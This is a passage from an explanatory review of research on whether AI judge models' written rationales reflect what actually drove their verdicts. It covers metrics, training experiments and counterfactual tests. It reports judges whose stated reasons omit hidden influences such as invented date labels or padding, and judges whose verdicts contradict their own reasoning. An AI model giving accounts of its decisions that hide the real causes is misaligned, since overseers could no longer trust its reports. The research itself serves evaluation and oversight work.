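In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert prefers response B because response A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, but also notes that B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and gave three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but its rationale scored zero. It praised the emoji and the heading that promised fewer than 100 characters, and never checked the length.

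The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 for rationale consistency. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The scoring is strict, since a sound reason gets no credit if the expert didn't mention it. The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model hiding its goals, but the test doesn't show any intention to deceive.

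A more lenient measure in Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive reasons. These are some of the results on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Of these, decisive reasons missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
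| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B, trained to judge | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The judges differ by less than six points in accuracy but by 47 points in how often they miss the decisive reasons. Reasoning improved the rationales of GPT-5 and Claude but not those of DeepSeek. These figures look much better than the 0.4 above because a rationale passes if it contains the decisive reasons, even if it leaves out others. The reference is also less human, since Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' comments into a single rationale and then decided whether each judge's rationale matched it.

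*Judging the Justification* (2026) evaluates whether a judge's rationale gives valid and well-supported reasons for the verdict, without comparing the rationale to a reference. A judge can therefore pass with a good reason that nobody else thought of.

A judge's written reasons may matter when it is used to train another model. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the judge and once with RRM-32B. Rewards rose in both runs, but on other tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Two judges are too few to show that RRM-32B's poorer reasons caused the difference.

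Wang and colleagues changed only the reward used to train a judge. One version earned a reward for the right verdict alone. The other multiplied that reward by a score for its reasons:

$$AP = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here $H$ is the number of expert reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the judge gave three, of which the first and third match. The score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the second and third match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.29, so the judge scores higher when its matching reasons come earlier.

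Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. With verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The combined reward also made the two judges more accurate. The larger one reached 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after verdict-only training. Part of this gain may come from the additional human information about each pair.

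When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A judge can therefore give good reasons and still make a choice that doesn't match them. Jeong and colleagues found examples of this, in which the rationale correctly described a flaw in the response the judge then chose.

### Finding out what moved the verdict

Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level in degrees Fahrenheit. Response A says 202. Response B says 212 and adds a paragraph about air pressure. The judge picks B and writes, "B is more accurate." An expert would give the same reason, but a judge that picks the longer response could also choose B and write the same sentence.

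To tell the two kinds of judge apart, an experimenter can change accuracy and length independently.

| Version | Correct response | Longer response | Judge that follows accuracy | Judge that follows length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B | B | B | B |
| Swap the two temperatures | A | B | A | B |
| Pad A and shorten B | B | A | B | A |
| Make the lengths equal | B | Neither | B | No preference |

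If the judge still picks B after the temperatures are swapped and again writes that B is more accurate, the rationale is false and length is the likely cause. A real judge may respond to both accuracy and length. If it picks B in the last version, where the lengths are equal, it does take accuracy into account, even if a large difference in length can outweigh it.

A cited reason may have affected the verdict even if removing it leaves the verdict unchanged. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations of denied requests, points out that when a decision has several independent reasons, fixing one of them doesn't change the decision. Similarly, a response that is both more accurate and safer may still win after losing one of these advantages.

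An experimenter can also edit the reasoning. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes tests that cut off a third of an explanation, replace it with dots or insert mistakes. If the verdict never changes, it probably did not depend on the explanation's content. Another approach is to test predictions drawn from an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. It makes the edit and counts how often the behaviour occurs. Both papers study language models in general, but the same tests would work on a judge.

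### What happened when researchers changed the input

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of responses with invented labels, then swapped the labels and left the responses unchanged. In one test, the labels dated one response to 1950 and the other to 2025. The researchers used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. The table shows how much the swap changed the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first response, and how often its reason mentioned the dates.

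| Judge | Factual: change | Factual: dates mentioned | Creative: change | Creative: dates mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the creative texts, but its written reasons never mentioned the dates. A judge could justify preferring a recent factual answer because it is more likely to be up to date, but it should then give that reason, and most judges did not. The models are mostly older ones, and the required format put the choice before the reason, so the reasons could not have influenced the choices. The experiment therefore covers explanations written after a verdict, not deliberation.

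The order of the verdict and the reasons matters. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of summaries that had the same content, except that one was padded with redundant text. It compared three procedures. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and then a short explanation. In the second, the prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge wrote notes with quotations on each criterion, was not allowed to change them afterwards, and then scored the summaries from the notes alone.

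| Procedure | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations that favour the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then explanation | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Four named criteria | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

Naming the criteria made the judges more responsive to padding, even though conciseness was one of the four. It may also have given them more ways to present extra length as a merit, such as calling it completeness. But the criteria prompt printed in the paper asks for the verdict before the explanation, so these judges may not have reasoned through the criteria before choosing.

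The notes helped, but this doesn't prove that the final reasons caused the verdict. The printed prompt still contains the summaries, so they could influence the verdict even if the judge's written reasons refer only to its notes. Proof-Before-Preference also produced ties in 82% to 94% of pairs before any padding. Ties are correct for summaries with the same content, but best-of-N would still need another way to choose between them. The paper gives no margins of error.

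Other experiments change the property that the judge is supposed to assess. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had seven judges decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits altered only the wording or format. Others made a claim too broad or too certain, for example by changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins". Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They changed it more often when the edit made a claim too broad than when it made a claim too certain.

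*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result for health advice. The researchers rewrote responses to reverse whether they met a given criterion, and the judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, though some rewrites may not have made the intended change. Neither study examined written reasons, but if changing a property does not change the verdict, a rationale that credits that property is hard to believe.

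### Whether the overall verdict follows the aspect scores

A judge that scores several aspects and then gives an overall verdict makes another check possible. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked how well a judge's own aspect scores predict its overall score. They had four judges compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then fitted the equation

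$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall score in judgment $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on aspect $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that aspect. The error $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the overall score that the aspects do not explain. They also tried a more flexible equation with squares and products of the aspect scores, but it explained only a little more.

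The unexplained share of the variation was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without it. Scores on most pairs of aspects had rank correlations above 0.93, so they added little separate information.

These figures probably exaggerate how far the judges departed from their own criteria. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject, so a judge might give the most weight to correctness for a mathematics problem and to style for a poem. Both verdicts could follow from the aspect scores, but an equation with a single set of weights would fit them badly. The method also measures only a statistical relationship, since it does not change any aspect to see whether the verdict changes.

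In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the judge answers yes or no to each item on a checklist, and an output normally passes only if every answer is yes. This fixed rule ensures that the overall result follows from the answers, although each answer could still have a cause the judge doesn't state.

### What each protocol lets a reader check

None of these studies compares the protocols by how well their written reasons explain the choice. The protocols do produce different records, some of which are easier to check than others.

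| Output | What a reader can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A bare score | Which candidate scored higher | All the reasons |
| Scores by aspect, combined by a rule | Which aspects decided the result | Why each aspect got its score |
| A pairwise rationale | Whether the stated difference is really there | How much that difference counted |
| List selection with a reason for each elimination | Whether each rejected candidate has the stated fault | Whether that fault caused the elimination |

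With aspect scores and a fixed rule, a reader can also recalculate the result with different weights, which makes steering possible in Guan and Du's tournament. A written critique with one overall score explains what is good or bad about one response, but the reader has to compare it with the other critiques to see why that response won. If two candidates tie and the system picks one at random, no critique can explain the choice.

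A judge that compares two solutions can point to the exact line where they differ. In a knockout, though, a candidate's elimination is explained only by a comparison with the opponent that beat it, and that opponent may have lost in the next round. A judge that chooses from a full list can explain every elimination in one text, and in mathematics a reader can check each alleged error. GenSelect's judge reads summaries, so the reader would also have to check that the error is in the original solution.

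Several methods that improve a judge's accuracy make its written reasons harder to interpret. For example, averaging scores or taking a vote over eight runs leaves eight rationales, which may disagree, and none of them alone explains the result.

A scalar reward model's score is the least readable output, but it is one of the easiest to test for causes. An experimenter can correct one fact in a response, or double its length, and measure how far the score moves. With a pairwise judge, a small effect may go unseen unless it changes the winner or the system also records the judge's probabilities.
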